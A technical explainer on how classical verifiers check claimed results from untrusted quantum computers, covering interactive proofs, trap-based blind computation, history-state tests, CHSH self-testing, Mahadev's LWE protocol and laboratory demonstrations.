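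At each layer, the verifier needs to know whether the added operation is new. If it isn't, the prover can write it as a combination of earlier ones, which the verifier can confirm. If the prover says it is new, the verifier picks a random operation from the existing group and secretly decides whether to combine it with the added one. The prover sees the result and must say whether the verifier combined them. If the operation is new, a prover with a quantum computer can tell. If it isn't, a dishonest prover can only guess, as with the two shuffled networks, and has about a 50 per cent chance of being caught. A classical computer can easily find the order of a group of twelve operations, but no efficient classical algorithm can find the order of a large solvable group when it can only combine and reverse operations through an oracle.

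A basis change is a layer of gates, such as Hadamard gates, that can turn a definite bit string into a superposition. *Classical verification of quantum circuits containing few basis changes* (Demarie, Ouyang and Fitzsimons, 2016) shows how to check a claimed output of a circuit with at most two such layers, provided the output is reasonably likely. The core of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm has this structure. In the simplest case, the output's amplitude is an average over exponentially many paths, and a classical computer can easily calculate any one path's contribution, so the verifier averages a random sample. If the output has probability 1/100, its amplitude has size 1/10, and 10,000 random paths estimate it to within about 0.01. The verifier still needs the prover to name the output, because it can't search through exponentially many candidates.

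Recursive Fourier sampling is an artificial problem that gave early evidence of quantum computers' advantage. Each node in a tree has a secret bit string, and each of its children provides one bit about that secret, but an oracle answers questions only about the bottom of the tree. The task is to work out one bit determined by the secret at the top. With 1,024-bit secrets and ten levels, a classical computer needs about 2^100 queries and a quantum computer about a thousand. *Interactive proofs with efficient quantum prover for recursive Fourier sampling* (McKague, 2010) describes a check in which the verifier asks for a node's secret, tests it at three random children, and repeats this for each of those children down to the bottom. In the ten-level example, the verifier makes 3^10, or 59,049, queries.

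### Mantri's recursive check

In Mantri's variant, each node has a code table that encodes its secret and a data table. The node's value is the data entry at the address given by the secret, and the other data entries are arbitrary. The code entry at an address is 0 if the number of positions where the secret and the address both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For the two-bit secret 10, the code entries at addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the node's value is the data entry at address 10. Each table entry is the value of a smaller node, down to the leaves, which the oracle stores.

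A quantum computer can query the whole code table in superposition. For the secret 10, this gives the four addresses amplitudes of 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −1/2. A Hadamard gate on each qubit then turns the state into 10 with certainty.

The verifier checks a claim about the top node as follows:

1. The prover names the node's secret.
2. The verifier picks three random addresses in the code table. The named secret implies a value for each entry, which gives three new claims about smaller nodes.
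3. The verifier adds a fourth claim, that the data entry at the named address has the value originally claimed for the node.
4. The two parties repeat these steps for all the new claims, one level at a time. The prover must name every secret for a level before it sees any of that level's random addresses.
5. At the bottom, the verifier looks up every remaining claim and rejects if any is false.

Mantri proves that if a list contains F false claims, the verifier accepts with probability at most 4^(−F), so it accepts a list with one false claim at most a quarter of the time. The proof is by induction, working up from the bottom level, where the verifier catches every false claim. The inductive step assumes that the bound holds one level down and that the prover is defending a false claim.

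If the prover names the true secret, the data claim must be false, and it survives with probability at most 1/4. The prover can do better by naming a wrong secret whose data entry happens to match its claim. But the code tables of two different secrets disagree in exactly half their entries. Each random code entry therefore gives a true claim half the time and a false one half the time, and a false one survives with probability at most 1/4. On average, each code check multiplies the prover's chance of survival by

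1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

Two code checks give (5/8)² = 25/64, or about 0.39. This is more than 1/4, so the bound would fail at the next level up. Three give (5/8)³ = 125/512, or about 0.244, which is just under 1/4, so the bound holds at every level. The verifier draws separate random addresses for each claim, so the chances for F false claims multiply to give 4^(−F).

The third check matters most in tall trees. With only two checks, a prover that kept naming suitable wrong secrets could pass 25 per cent of the time in a tree of height one, 39 per cent at height two and 74 per cent at height ten. With three, this strategy works at most 24 per cent of the time at any height. Five independent runs of the full protocol reduce the soundness error to less than one in a thousand.

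The result's importance is theoretical, since nobody needs the answer to this problem and the result depends on a specially constructed oracle. Relative to that oracle, the problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problem classes that starts with those whose answers have certificates and extends well beyond them. So an answer that can be checked efficiently by questioning a quantum computer need not have anything like a certificate.

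### Choosing a method

An overseer should start with the simplest check that the output allows, and use a general protocol only if there isn't one.

| Output | Class of check | Method | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation, or another answer with a certificate | Public | Test the certificate | A classical computer |
| Order of a solvable group | Secret-based | Protocol of Le Gall and colleagues | A classical computer, with no hardness assumption |
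| Likely output of a circuit with two basis changes | Public | Path sampling, as in Demarie and colleagues | The circuit and the claimed output |
| Other yes-or-no answer | Secret-based or quantum | Mahadev's protocol, or a repeat run | The hardness of LWE, or a trusted second quantum computer |
| Samples | Secret-based or brute-force | Protocol of Kalai and colleagues, or cross-entropy for small circuits | The hardness of LWE, or exponential computing time |
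| Estimated physical quantity | Quantum | Another device or a laboratory measurement | Independent errors and a stated precision |
| Trained model, claimed accuracy | Secret-based | Held-out test | Representative data that the prover hasn't seen |
| Trained model, claimed to be the best of its type | Public, for a few problems | List check of Caro and colleagues | Detailed prior knowledge of the data |

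## Checking with a small trusted quantum device or two separated machines

A verifier can check any problem in BQP if it has a small trusted quantum device or uses two entangled machines that can't communicate. Soundness requires no hardness assumption, and the honest provers are efficient.

### Broadbent's protocol

*How to Verify a Quantum Computation* (Broadbent, 2015) describes a protocol for a verifier that can only prepare qubits and needs no quantum memory or gates. The verifier sends the prover single qubits, each in one of ten fixed states, and the prover runs the circuit on them. Some rounds perform the real computation, while others are tests whose results the verifier already knows. Encryption prevents the prover from telling which rounds are tests.

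In the classical one-time pad, a random secret key determines whether the sender flips each bit. The *quantum one-time pad* needs two key bits for each qubit, a and b. If b is 1, the verifier prepares the qubit as though a Z gate had acted on it, which reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1. If a is 1, the preparation includes the effect of an X gate, which swaps the amplitudes for 0 and 1.

To a prover without the key, the qubit is an average over four equally likely cases. Physicists describe such averages with a two-by-two table called a density matrix, written ρ. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1, and the other two entries record how the amplitudes would interfere. Averaging over the keys gives

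(1/4) × (ρ + ZρZ + XρX + XZρZX) = I/2,

where I/2 has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. For example, take a qubit with a probability of 0.8 for 0 and off-diagonal entries of 0.4. The Z gate changes 0.4 to −0.4, and the X gate changes 0.8 to 0.2. Over the four cases, the probability of 0 is 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which averages 0.5. The off-diagonal entries are 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, which average zero. Every other starting state gives the same result, so the encrypted qubit tells the prover nothing.

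The prover can still compute on encrypted qubits, because the verifier can work out how most gates change the key. Addition in this table is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

| Gate | Effect on the data | Change to the key |
|---|---|---|
| X | Swaps the amplitudes for 0 and 1 | a becomes a + 1 |
| Z | Reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1 | b becomes b + 1 |
| Hadamard | Turns 0 into plus and 1 into minus, and back | a and b change places |
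| CNOT | Flips the second qubit if the first is 1 | a₂ becomes a₁ + a₂, and b₁ becomes b₁ + b₂ |

These are all Clifford gates, and a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of those. A useful quantum circuit also needs the T gate, which rotates the amplitude for 1 by 45 degrees in the complex plane. If the pad has swapped the two amplitudes, the T gate rotates the wrong one. Undoing the pad then leaves an unwanted 90-degree rotation, known as a P gate. The prover has to correct this when a is 1 and not when a is 0, but the verifier can't reveal a. Broadbent solves the problem with an extra qubit, called a magic state, for each T gate:

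1. The verifier sends a qubit that already contains the 45-degree rotation. It also contains a fresh pad and, depending on a secret random bit y, a P gate.
2. The prover applies a CNOT gate to the magic qubit and the data qubit, measures the data qubit and reports the result c. The data, with the T gate applied, is now on the magic qubit.
3. The verifier sends the bit x = a + c + y, and the prover applies a P gate if x is 1.
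4. The verifier updates the key.

Since y is random, x is random too and gives nothing away about a.

The verifier secretly chooses one of three kinds of round, each with probability 1/3. In a computation round, the prover runs the real circuit on qubits that start as 0. In an X-test, the qubits also start as 0, but the verifier replaces the magic states with qubits that make each T step do nothing. In a Z-test, the qubits start as plus. CNOT gates have no effect on two 0s or two pluses, so the data should never change in either test, and the verifier can predict many of the results the prover reports.

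Hadamard gates would spoil this, because they turn 0 into plus. Broadbent therefore replaces each one with the sequence H P H P H P H, which has the same effect as a single Hadamard. In a test round, the P gates do nothing and the four remaining Hadamards cancel.

To prove that no prover can distinguish the rounds, Broadbent considers an equivalent protocol in which the verifier sends the prover one half of each entangled pair and keeps the other. *Classical verification of quantum depth* (2022) uses this version, with one pair for each qubit and one for each T gate in the computation. The verifier measures its halves to determine what the prover's halves contained. It can do this after the prover has finished, so the choice between test and computation need not be made until then.

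The encryption also limits how a prover can cheat. Averaged over the keys, any deviation is equivalent to a random pattern of X and Z gates just before the prover's measurements. Z gates don't change a measured 0 or 1, so a deviation is harmful only if it flips a reported result. Each result is checked by one of the two kinds of test, so a test round catches a harmful flip at least half the time.

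Two-thirds of the rounds are tests, so the verifier rejects a prover that always cheats with probability at least 1/3. If the claim is false, the prover does better by running the circuit honestly and relying on an unlucky output. The verifier then rejects only in a computation round where the circuit gives the right answer, which happens with probability at least 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The soundness error is therefore at most 7/9, while completeness is at least 8/9. This gap is small, but repetition widens it enough that both kinds of error fall below one in a thousand after about 1,120 rounds, if the verifier requires five-sixths of them to pass.

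### Blind computation with trap qubits

Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi had proposed a different method in 2012. It uses measurement-based quantum computing, in which the prover entangles many qubits in a fixed pattern, called a graph state, and then measures them one at a time. The measurement angles determine what the machine computes, and each result can affect later angles.

The verifier prepares each qubit with a secret rotation and adds the same rotation to the measurement angle it sends. It also adds a half-turn at random, which reverses the meaning of the result. The prover sees random angles and results, so it learns the size and layout of the computation but not what the computation is. Researchers therefore call the protocol blind. In Broadbent's protocol, the prover knows the circuit, and the verifier hides only the data and the type of round.

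As *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) points out, blindness doesn't prevent a machine from giving wrong answers. The verifier therefore adds traps, which are qubits whose measurement results it can predict. *Optimizing Resource Costs* (2026) explains how to make a trap by surrounding a qubit with dummy qubits, each prepared as 0 or 1. The gate that links neighbours in the graph can't entangle a qubit with a definite 0 or 1, so the trap stays unentangled with the other qubits. The instructions for a trap look the same as those for any other qubit.

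*Securing Quantum Computations in the NISQ Era* (2020) compares a prover that can recognise tests to car makers whose engines cut their power to pass bench tests but behaved quite differently on the road.

Fitzsimons and Kashefi put the traps in the same graph as the computation. This makes the graph larger, and reaching high confidence requires an error-corrected quantum computer. *Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (2021) introduced a more practical version with separate test and computation rounds, as in Broadbent's protocol. The verifier colours the graph so that no two neighbours have the same colour. In each test round, it picks a colour at random and makes the qubits of that colour traps and the rest dummies. With K colours, a test round detects a harmful deviation with probability at least 1/K. A line or square grid needs only two colours.

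### How many test rounds are enough

Suppose a machine corrupts a fraction f of the rounds, a test catches a corrupted round half the time, and the verifier rejects at the first failed test. The machine then passes all t tests with probability (1 − f/2)^t.

| Rounds corrupted | Chance that a given test fails | Tests needed for a 99 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 17 |
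| 25 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 35 |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 90 |
| 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 919 |

The verifier repeats the same job many times and takes the majority answer. This protects against a single false answer, whereas randomly sampling a data centre's jobs gives little protection against one. If honest rounds are always right, a machine has to corrupt about half of the rounds to change the majority, and 17 tests will probably catch it. If honest rounds are right only two-thirds of the time, corrupting a quarter of the rounds is enough, so the verifier needs 35 tests.

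Real machines also fail tests because of noise, so the verifier must tolerate some failures. *Error Mitigation of BQP Computations using Measurement-Based Verification* (2023) suggests measuring the normal failure rate by running many test rounds beforehand. Suppose it is 10 per cent. A machine that corrupts half the rounds fails at least 25 per cent of its tests, so the verifier could set the limit at 17.5 per cent. About 410 test rounds would then keep the chances of rejecting an honest machine and accepting a dishonest one below 1 per cent each.

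An operator whose hardware is secretly less noisy than it claims could use the allowance for noise to cheat in some rounds. This can distort a numerical answer, but it doesn't change the outcome of a majority vote as long as the corrupted rounds remain a minority.

### Verifying a numerical estimate

Many quantum jobs estimate an average, such as the energy of a molecule, from many rounds that each give +1 or −1. A majority vote can't correct errors in this average. Changing one of N results from +1 to −1 lowers the average by 2/N, so corrupting a fraction f of the rounds can shift it by as much as 2f.

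Earlier ways of verifying an average either gave weak guarantees or made the quantum computer calculate the average itself, which requires many more qubits or a long-lived quantum memory. *Verifiable blind observable estimation* (Yang, Kashefi and Ollivier, 2025) avoids both problems. The quantum computer runs one round at a time, with traps in randomly chosen test rounds, and the verifier averages the results of the computation rounds on an ordinary computer. If the share of failed tests reaches a limit ω, the verifier discards the result.

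The limit works because the prover can't distinguish test rounds from computation rounds. A test exposes a corrupted round with probability at least 1/K, so a prover that stays under the limit has almost certainly corrupted no more than a fraction of about Kω of the computation rounds. The average can then be wrong by about 2Kω, plus ordinary sampling error. To guarantee an error below ε, the verifier needs 2Kω to be less than ε. The paper's main theorem requires only that Kω be less than ε, but its proof needs the factor of two.

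This condition is demanding. With two colours and a permitted error of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, ω must be below 2.5 per cent, and an honest machine must fail less often than that. In the yes-or-no example, the verifier could tolerate 17.5 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds when the estimate is one step in a larger computation. A classical AI system that repeatedly called a quantum computer during an optimisation would need this property.

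### Measuring a history state

A verifier that can measure qubits but not prepare them can check a computation after it has finished. The prover prepares a *history state*, which holds every step of the computation in superposition, because keeping a log would ruin the computation. Richard Feynman and Alexei Kitaev developed the underlying construction.

Consider a circuit that applies two Hadamard gates to a qubit that starts as 0. The first gate turns it into plus and the second turns it back into 0. The history state has a data qubit and a clock with three possible readings, each with amplitude 1/√3:

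- clock 0, with the data qubit in 0
- clock 1, with the data qubit in plus
- clock 2, with the data qubit in 0

The prover can build this state without looking at any step, by putting the clock into superposition and applying each gate only for the clock readings that come after it. A correct history obeys four rules, and the verifier can test each of them:

| Rule | Test | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
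| The computation starts correctly | Measure the clock and the data | Clock 0 and data 1 |
| The first gate is right | Undo the gate at clock 1, then compare clock readings 0 and 1 | The two parts have opposite signs |
| The second gate is right | Undo the gate at clock 2, then compare clock readings 1 and 2 | The two parts have opposite signs |
| The claimed answer is right | Measure the clock and the data | Clock 2 and the wrong data value |

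The gate tests work like the Hadamard measurement that distinguishes plus from minus. If the prover applied the first gate correctly, undoing it makes the data the same at clock readings 0 and 1. The clock is then in an equal superposition of the two readings with matching signs, so the test never finds opposite signs. The test sometimes finds opposite signs if the data differs.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the circuit's answer is 1. If it sends the correct history state, it fails the answer test whenever the clock reads 2, which happens a third of the time. It could instead forge the last entry by setting the data to 1 where the clock reads 2. This passes the answer test but fails the test of the second gate a third of the time. With one of the four tests chosen at random, either strategy fails with probability 1/12, or 8.3 per cent.

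The prover is less likely to be caught if it spreads the error over the whole history. In the best forgery, the amplitude shrinks from one clock reading to the next, so the clock reads 2 less than 5 per cent of the time. But the shrinking amplitudes make both gate tests fail sometimes. The failure probabilities of the four tests add up to 1 − √3/2, or about 13.4 per cent, so a test chosen at random fails 3.3 per cent of the time. No forged state can fail less often, however powerful the prover. A true claim passes every test, and testing 136 copies of the state gives the verifier a 99 per cent chance of catching a false one.

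Each test involves only the clock and the qubits that one gate acts on. With a suitable encoding of the clock, that is only a handful of qubits, even for a circuit with millions of gates. Physicists call a set of local rules like this a local Hamiltonian, and the total failure rate is the state's energy. A verifier that can measure only one qubit at a time can't carry out the gate tests directly, so it measures the few relevant qubits separately, some after a Hadamard gate, and estimates the energy from many copies of the state. Even a correct history then gives varying results, so the verifier has to compare averages.

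A longer history gives the prover more places to spread the lie, so the lowest rate at which a false claim can fail the check shrinks as a power of the number of gates. This makes the method resource-intensive for long computations.

### Two machines and the CHSH game

A classical verifier, which can't prepare or measure qubits, can use the correlations between two separated machines' answers to learn what the machines do with their qubits. The usual tool is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier sends a random bit x to one machine and y to the other, and they reply with bits a and b. The machines win if a and b differ when x and y are both 1, or match in the other three cases.

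Without entanglement, the machines can win at most 75 per cent of the time. Suppose each has a fixed answer for each question. If they win the three cases that require matching answers, all four answers must be the same, so they lose the fourth case, which requires different answers. Random answers don't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones.

With entanglement, the two machines can win about 85 per cent of the time. They share two qubits with amplitude 1/√2 for each of 00 and 11. Each machine can measure its qubit at an angle, where 0 degrees distinguishes 0 from 1 and 45 degrees distinguishes plus from minus. The probability that their results match is the squared cosine of the difference between their angles. The first machine uses 0 degrees for question 0 and 45 degrees for question 1. The second uses 22.5 degrees for question 0 and −22.5 degrees for question 1. When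 the answers should match, the angles differ by 22.5 degrees, and the answers match with probability 0.854. When both questions are 1, the answers should differ. The angles are then 67.5 degrees apart, and the answers differ with probability 0.854.

This is the highest score that quantum mechanics allows, and there is essentially only one way to reach it. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) explains that machines scoring close to the maximum must share nearly this entangled pair and make nearly these measurements. The verifier can therefore identify the machines' states and measurements from their classical answers, which is called *self-testing*. About 860 games are enough to distinguish a perfect quantum pair from a classical one with 99 per cent confidence, but identifying the state requires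 a more precise estimate of the score.

With self-testing, the verifier doesn't need its own quantum device. When one machine measures its half of an entangled pair, the other half takes on a state that depends on the result. The first machine reports the result to the verifier but not to the second machine, so the verifier has in effect prepared a secret qubit on the second machine.

Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani used self-testing in 2013 to give a purely classical verifier control over two quantum machines. Their protocol required a very large number of CHSH games, and the resources it needed, though polynomial, were far too great for practical use. In Grilo's 2019 protocol, the verifier asks each machine only one question. It mixes self-tests with tests of a history state and uses the machines' certified measurements instead of its own measuring device. Aaronson and colleagues note that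 in both protocols each machine needs only a polynomial-size quantum circuit and polynomially many shared pairs.

Coladangelo, Grilo, Jeffery and Vidick reduced the work much further by avoiding the history state. They used self-testing to prepare the ten states in Broadbent's protocol, and the total work then grows only slightly faster than the number of gates. The number of rounds in their blind version grows with the number of successive layers of T gates, while a second version that isn't blind needs only two rounds.

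The CHSH game cannot certify everything needed to prepare ten states. The machines could, for example, reverse the meaning of some measurement results on one qubit but not on another. To catch this, the verifier asks the first machine to measure its qubits jointly in pairs, which entangles the corresponding qubits on the second machine. Certain measurements on those qubits must then give opposite results, and a reversal on only one qubit would make them match. The machines could still replace i with −i in every amplitude without changing any of their answers, but this would not affect the computation's output.

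Checks that use two machines depend on the machines not communicating. No signal can travel 300 metres in under a microsecond, so if the machines are that far apart and the verifier gets their answers faster than that, it can rely on distance to rule out communication. Grilo's protocol suits this arrangement because the machines can prepare the history state before the questions arrive and then only have to measure. A protocol with many rounds of computation takes longer, so the verifier usually has to rely on isolating the machines instead.

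### Laboratory demonstrations

Laboratories have tested parts of these protocols on very small computations. The early experiments used only photons. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), a review, describes one that checked correlations between measurement results and used Bell inequalities, a family of tests that includes CHSH, to confirm that the prover could entangle qubits. Photons often get lost, so these experiments had to discard incomplete runs. Discarding runs becomes impractical for larger computations and can create security gaps.

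*Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons* (Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem with a server that stored qubits in ions. The server held a calcium ion, which served as a memory and could keep its state for about ten seconds, and a strontium ion, which emitted photons into an optical fibre. The client only had to measure each photon's polarisation, which set the strontium ion's state without revealing it to the server. The two ions could in principle carry out a chain of any length, because the server reused the strontium ion after each measurement.

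The computations were rotations of a single qubit, which anyone can check by hand. The error rate in the test rounds was 20.1 per cent on the first qubit and 9.5 per cent on the second. From these rates, Drmota and colleagues predicted that a full two-qubit test would fail about 18 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent limit for verification. They calculated that with 24,000 rounds, including 14,400 tests, the chance of accepting a wrong answer and the chance of rejecting a right one would each fall to 1 in 100,000. They did not carry out this verification, so Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the experiment as a successful implementation of the protocol.

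A three-qubit chain had too many errors to verify, mainly because of the gate that entangled the two ions. The tolerable error rate for a chain of q qubits is about 1 − (3/4)^(2/q), or roughly 6 per cent for ten qubits and 0.6 per cent for a hundred. Numerical estimates would be harder still. With a test failure rate of 18 per cent and two colours, Yang and colleagues' method could guarantee an average only to within about 0.72 on a scale from −1 to +1.

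The experiment also showed how a trusted device can leak information. The quantum states themselves revealed only about 0.03 bits per qubit to the server. But one of the client's two detectors responded 6.6 nanoseconds later than the other, and the server could have used the timing to guess the client's results. A cable about 1.3 metres longer would have removed the timing difference.

Yang and colleagues cite two more demonstrations from 2025, one with verifier and prover on the same ion-trap chip and one with several clients using photons. *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (2026) demonstrated the blind part of the method on superconducting qubits. Its client and server were separate modules that together ran a T gate over three measured steps, and the researchers checked that the server's qubit didn't reveal the computation. This check of blindness didn't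 test whether the client would notice a wrong answer.

Distance adds further errors. *Hardware requirements for trapped-ion based verifiable blind quantum computing* (2024) simulated a five-qubit chain with the client 50 kilometres from the server. The best ion traps of the time met each hardware requirement when the simulation assumed no other imperfections, but secure blind computation was impossible with all the imperfections combined.

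## Checking a quantum computer with only a classical computer

A verifier can test a history state one qubit at a time if it can measure each qubit either directly or after a Hadamard gate. A classical verifier can't measure qubits, so the prover has to do it, and a dishonest prover could invent the results. Mahadev's 2018 protocol uses cryptography to prevent this. The prover has to commit to a quantum state before it learns how the verifier will check it, and it can't decode its own measurement results.

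### Trapdoor claw-free functions

The protocol uses pairs of functions, f₀ and f₁, that give the same outputs for different inputs. Cryptographers call two inputs that share an output a *claw*. In this toy pair, each function takes two bits:

| Input | f₀ | f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | C |
| 01 | B | D |
| 10 | C | B |
| 11 | D | A |

Output B comes from 01 under f₀ and from 10 under f₁, so these two inputs form a claw. Anyone can find the claw in a table this small, but in a real *trapdoor claw-free* pair of functions, the inputs are so long that no efficient machine can find both halves of a claw. A machine can easily find one half by choosing any input and computing its output. The verifier generates the pair of functions together with a secret trapdoor, which lets it work back from an output to both inputs.

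LWE provides such pairs. In the earlier example, the secret numbers were 3 and 5, and the inexact equations had 8 and 16 on the right-hand side, modulo 17. Let f₀ turn an input (a, b) into the two numbers 2a + 7b and 4a + b, plus a little random noise. Let f₁ do the same but also add 8 to the first number and 16 to the second. Before the noise, f₁ turns (1, 1) into 0 and 4, and f₀ turns (4, 6) into 16 and 5. Modulo 17, these outputs differ by only one in each place, and the noise hides the difference. The two inputs therefore form a claw, and subtracting (1, 1) from (4, 6) gives the secret, (3, 5), so anyone who could find claws could solve LWE.

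The verifier can also make pairs that have no claws. It uses more equations than unknowns and replaces the right-hand sides with random numbers, so the outputs of f₀ and f₁ don't overlap. The prover can't tell which kind of pair it has received, because distinguishing slightly wrong equations from random numbers is as hard as LWE.

### The four messages

1. The verifier chooses history-state tests at random, which determines how it needs each qubit measured. For each qubit, it sends a function key, the public description of a function pair. The pair has claws if the verifier wants a Hadamard measurement and no claws if it wants a direct one. The verifier keeps the trapdoors.
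2. The prover prepares the history state. For each qubit, it puts all the possible inputs into superposition, then computes f₀ where the qubit is 0 and f₁ where the qubit is 1. It measures only the outputs and sends them to the verifier. These classical strings are its commitment.
3. The verifier flips a coin and announces either a test round or a measurement round.
4. In a test round, the prover measures each qubit and its input directly, and the verifier checks that they give the committed output. In a measurement round, the prover applies Hadamard gates to the qubits and the inputs before measuring them. The verifier decodes the results and applies the history-state tests.

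For a direct measurement, the verifier has the result after the second message. The functions used in this case have no claws, so each output comes from only one of them, and measuring the output also measures the qubit. The verifier uses the trapdoor to read off 0 or 1 and ignores what the prover later reports for that qubit. The prover doesn't know that the qubit has already been measured.

For a Hadamard measurement, suppose the qubit is in the plus state and the prover's output in the toy example is B. The prover then holds an equal superposition of qubit 0 with input 01 and qubit 1 with input 10. In a test round, it reports one of these, and either answer passes. In a measurement round, it applies three Hadamard gates and gets 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with probability 1/4. The first bit is the result for the qubit, and it looks random to the prover.

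The verifier knows that the two inputs, 01 and 10, differ in both positions, so it adds the last two bits to the first, modulo 2. All four results give 0, the correct answer for plus. A minus state would have produced 001, 010, 100 or 111, which all give 1. In general, the verifier adds only the bits at positions where the two inputs differ, so it needs to know both halves of the claw.

### Why the prover can't steer the result

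A dishonest prover might report results that no real state could produce. For example, it might report that a qubit always gives 0 when measured directly and always gives plus when measured in the Hadamard basis. A real qubit in state 0 would give plus only half the time.

To attempt this, the prover could choose the input 01, compute f₀ and send B. It can then pass any test round by reporting 0 and 01. In a measurement round, it needs to send bits that decode to 0, but the decoding depends on where 01 differs from the other half of the claw, and the prover doesn't know that half. Mahadev's proof requires that the other half be hard to find, and also that the prover be unable to predict the single bit that the decoding adds, even slightly better than by guessing. LWE guarantees this too, provided the verifier rules out a string of zeros, for which that bit is always 0. The decoded result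 is therefore random, as it would be for a real qubit in state 0.

The prover can still reverse a decoded result by flipping the first bit, but an honest prover would get the same results by applying a Z gate before committing. Flipping the bit is therefore equivalent to choosing a different state, and no state passes the history tests if the claim is false. Mahadev proved that if a prover always passes the test round, its measurement results match those of some real quantum state, up to differences that no efficient machine could detect.

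### Soundness error and repetition

Each run uses enough copies of the history state that an honest prover with a true claim passes almost every time. If the claim is false, a prover that always passes the test round almost always fails the measurement round. A cheating prover should therefore succeed about half the time, by preparing for one kind of round and passing when that round comes up.

Mahadev's proof gives a weaker bound, a soundness error of 3/4. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (Chia, Chung and Yamakawa, 2020) explains why. The prover's state can be a superposition of a part that passes the test round and a part that fails it. The verifier accepts each part at most about half the time, but the two parts can interfere, so the same limit doesn't immediately follow for the whole state.

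With a soundness error of 3/4, the verifier needs 49 accepted runs to bring the total error below one in a million, since (3/4)^49 is about 0.76 in a million. Alagic, Childs and colleagues (2019), in *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation*, reduced the error to 1/2 plus a negligible amount (one that shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key length), so 20 runs are enough.

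Running the protocol 49 times in sequence takes 196 messages. Running the copies in parallel takes only four, but the prover then sees all the coin flips before it answers and can coordinate its answers. For some classical protocols, parallel repetition doesn't reduce the error at all. Alagic et al. and Chia et al. independently proved that it does reduce the error for Mahadev's protocol. Alagic et al. showed that the error with k parallel copies is at most 2^(−k) plus a negligible amount.

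### Fewer messages and faster verifiers

Alagic and colleagues then reduced the protocol to a single message from the prover. First, they made the keys independent of the claim, so the verifier can publish one set of keys and receive proofs of many claims from different provers. To do this, the verifier decides at random how to measure each qubit. These choices suit a given history test about a quarter of the time, so the prover has to supply several times as many copies.

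Second, they used the Fiat–Shamir method to remove the coin flips, so the prover computes the coins by hashing its own commitments. A dishonest prover could then privately keep changing its commitments until the hash gives only test rounds, which it can always pass. With 20 parallel copies, this takes about a million attempts, or about a thousand steps of a quantum search. With 256 copies, even a quantum search would take about 2^128 steps. The security proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, although no real hash is one.

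The verifier still needs its trapdoors to decode the measurement rounds, so a court or another regulator couldn't check the proof without them. The verifier could reveal the trapdoors afterwards, but the other party would have to trust that the prover hadn't received them earlier. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (2026) reports that recent attempts to let anyone check a proof classically depend on obfuscation or an idealised version of it. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that people can run it but not understand it.

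In Mahadev's protocol, the verifier's work grows as a power of the computation's length. Chia and colleagues reduced this to a power of the logarithm of the length by having the prover also carry out the verifier's checks, on encrypted trapdoors. Their method requires obfuscation and an idealised hash. *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) achieved similar efficiency without an idealised hash, but it still requires obfuscation and also assumes that LWE is hard. The saving is large for long computations, because going from a million steps to a billion raises the base-2 logarithm only from about 20 to about 30.

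### The barrier to one-message checks

*Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why one-message protocols have relied on idealised hashes. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can test it in a game with an attacker. Almost all standard cryptographic assumptions are falsifiable, including LWE, for which the referee gives the attacker either slightly wrong equations or random numbers and checks whether the attacker can tell which it received.

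The barrier concerns QMA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a quantum state as their certificate. If some of these problems are hard enough even for a machine that can search for classical certificates, no black-box proof can show that a one-message check for them is secure under a falsifiable assumption.

A black-box proof is a procedure that turns any successful cheater into an attacker that wins the referee's game. Barhoush and colleagues construct an imaginary cheater whose false claims and proofs look exactly like the true claims and honest proofs generated by an efficient program. The procedure can't distinguish the two, so it must also win the game when it uses the honest program. Together, the procedure and the honest program are an efficient attack, so the assumption was already false.

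This doesn't rule out a one-message check for BQP. A quantum referee can solve a BQP problem and see whether a claim is false, so the soundness of the check is a falsifiable assumption. Barhoush and colleagues expect a more limited barrier for BQP but haven't proved one. Their result also doesn't apply if the prover has to choose its false claim before it sees the keys. An auditor could arrange this by fixing the circuit and input before generating new keys.

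### Turning a two-machine game into a one-machine protocol

Two-machine protocols work only if the machines can't communicate. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, showed how one machine can play both parts, with encryption taking the place of distance. Their compiler uses quantum homomorphic encryption, which allows a machine to run quantum operations on encrypted data without decrypting it. For the CHSH game, it works as follows:

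1. The verifier encrypts the first question, x, and sends it.
2. The prover prepares an entangled pair and measures one qubit at the angle for x, working under the encryption. It returns an encrypted answer that it can't read.
3. The verifier sends the second question, y, without encryption.
4. The prover measures the other qubit at the angle for y and returns the answer.

The verifier decrypts the first answer and scores the game as usual. The prover gives its first answer before y arrives, so that answer can't depend on y. The second answer can't usefully depend on x, because the prover can't read x. An honest quantum prover still wins about 85 per cent of the time, while an efficient classical prover wins at most negligibly more than 75 per cent.

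The proof for classical provers relies on rewinding. After the prover's first answer, one can ask it one of the two possible second questions, restore its earlier state and ask the other. This gives a fixed answer to each question, as a separate machine without entanglement would give. Nobody can rewind a quantum prover in this way, so the 2022 paper shows how to test whether a machine is quantum, but not whether a quantum machine is honest.

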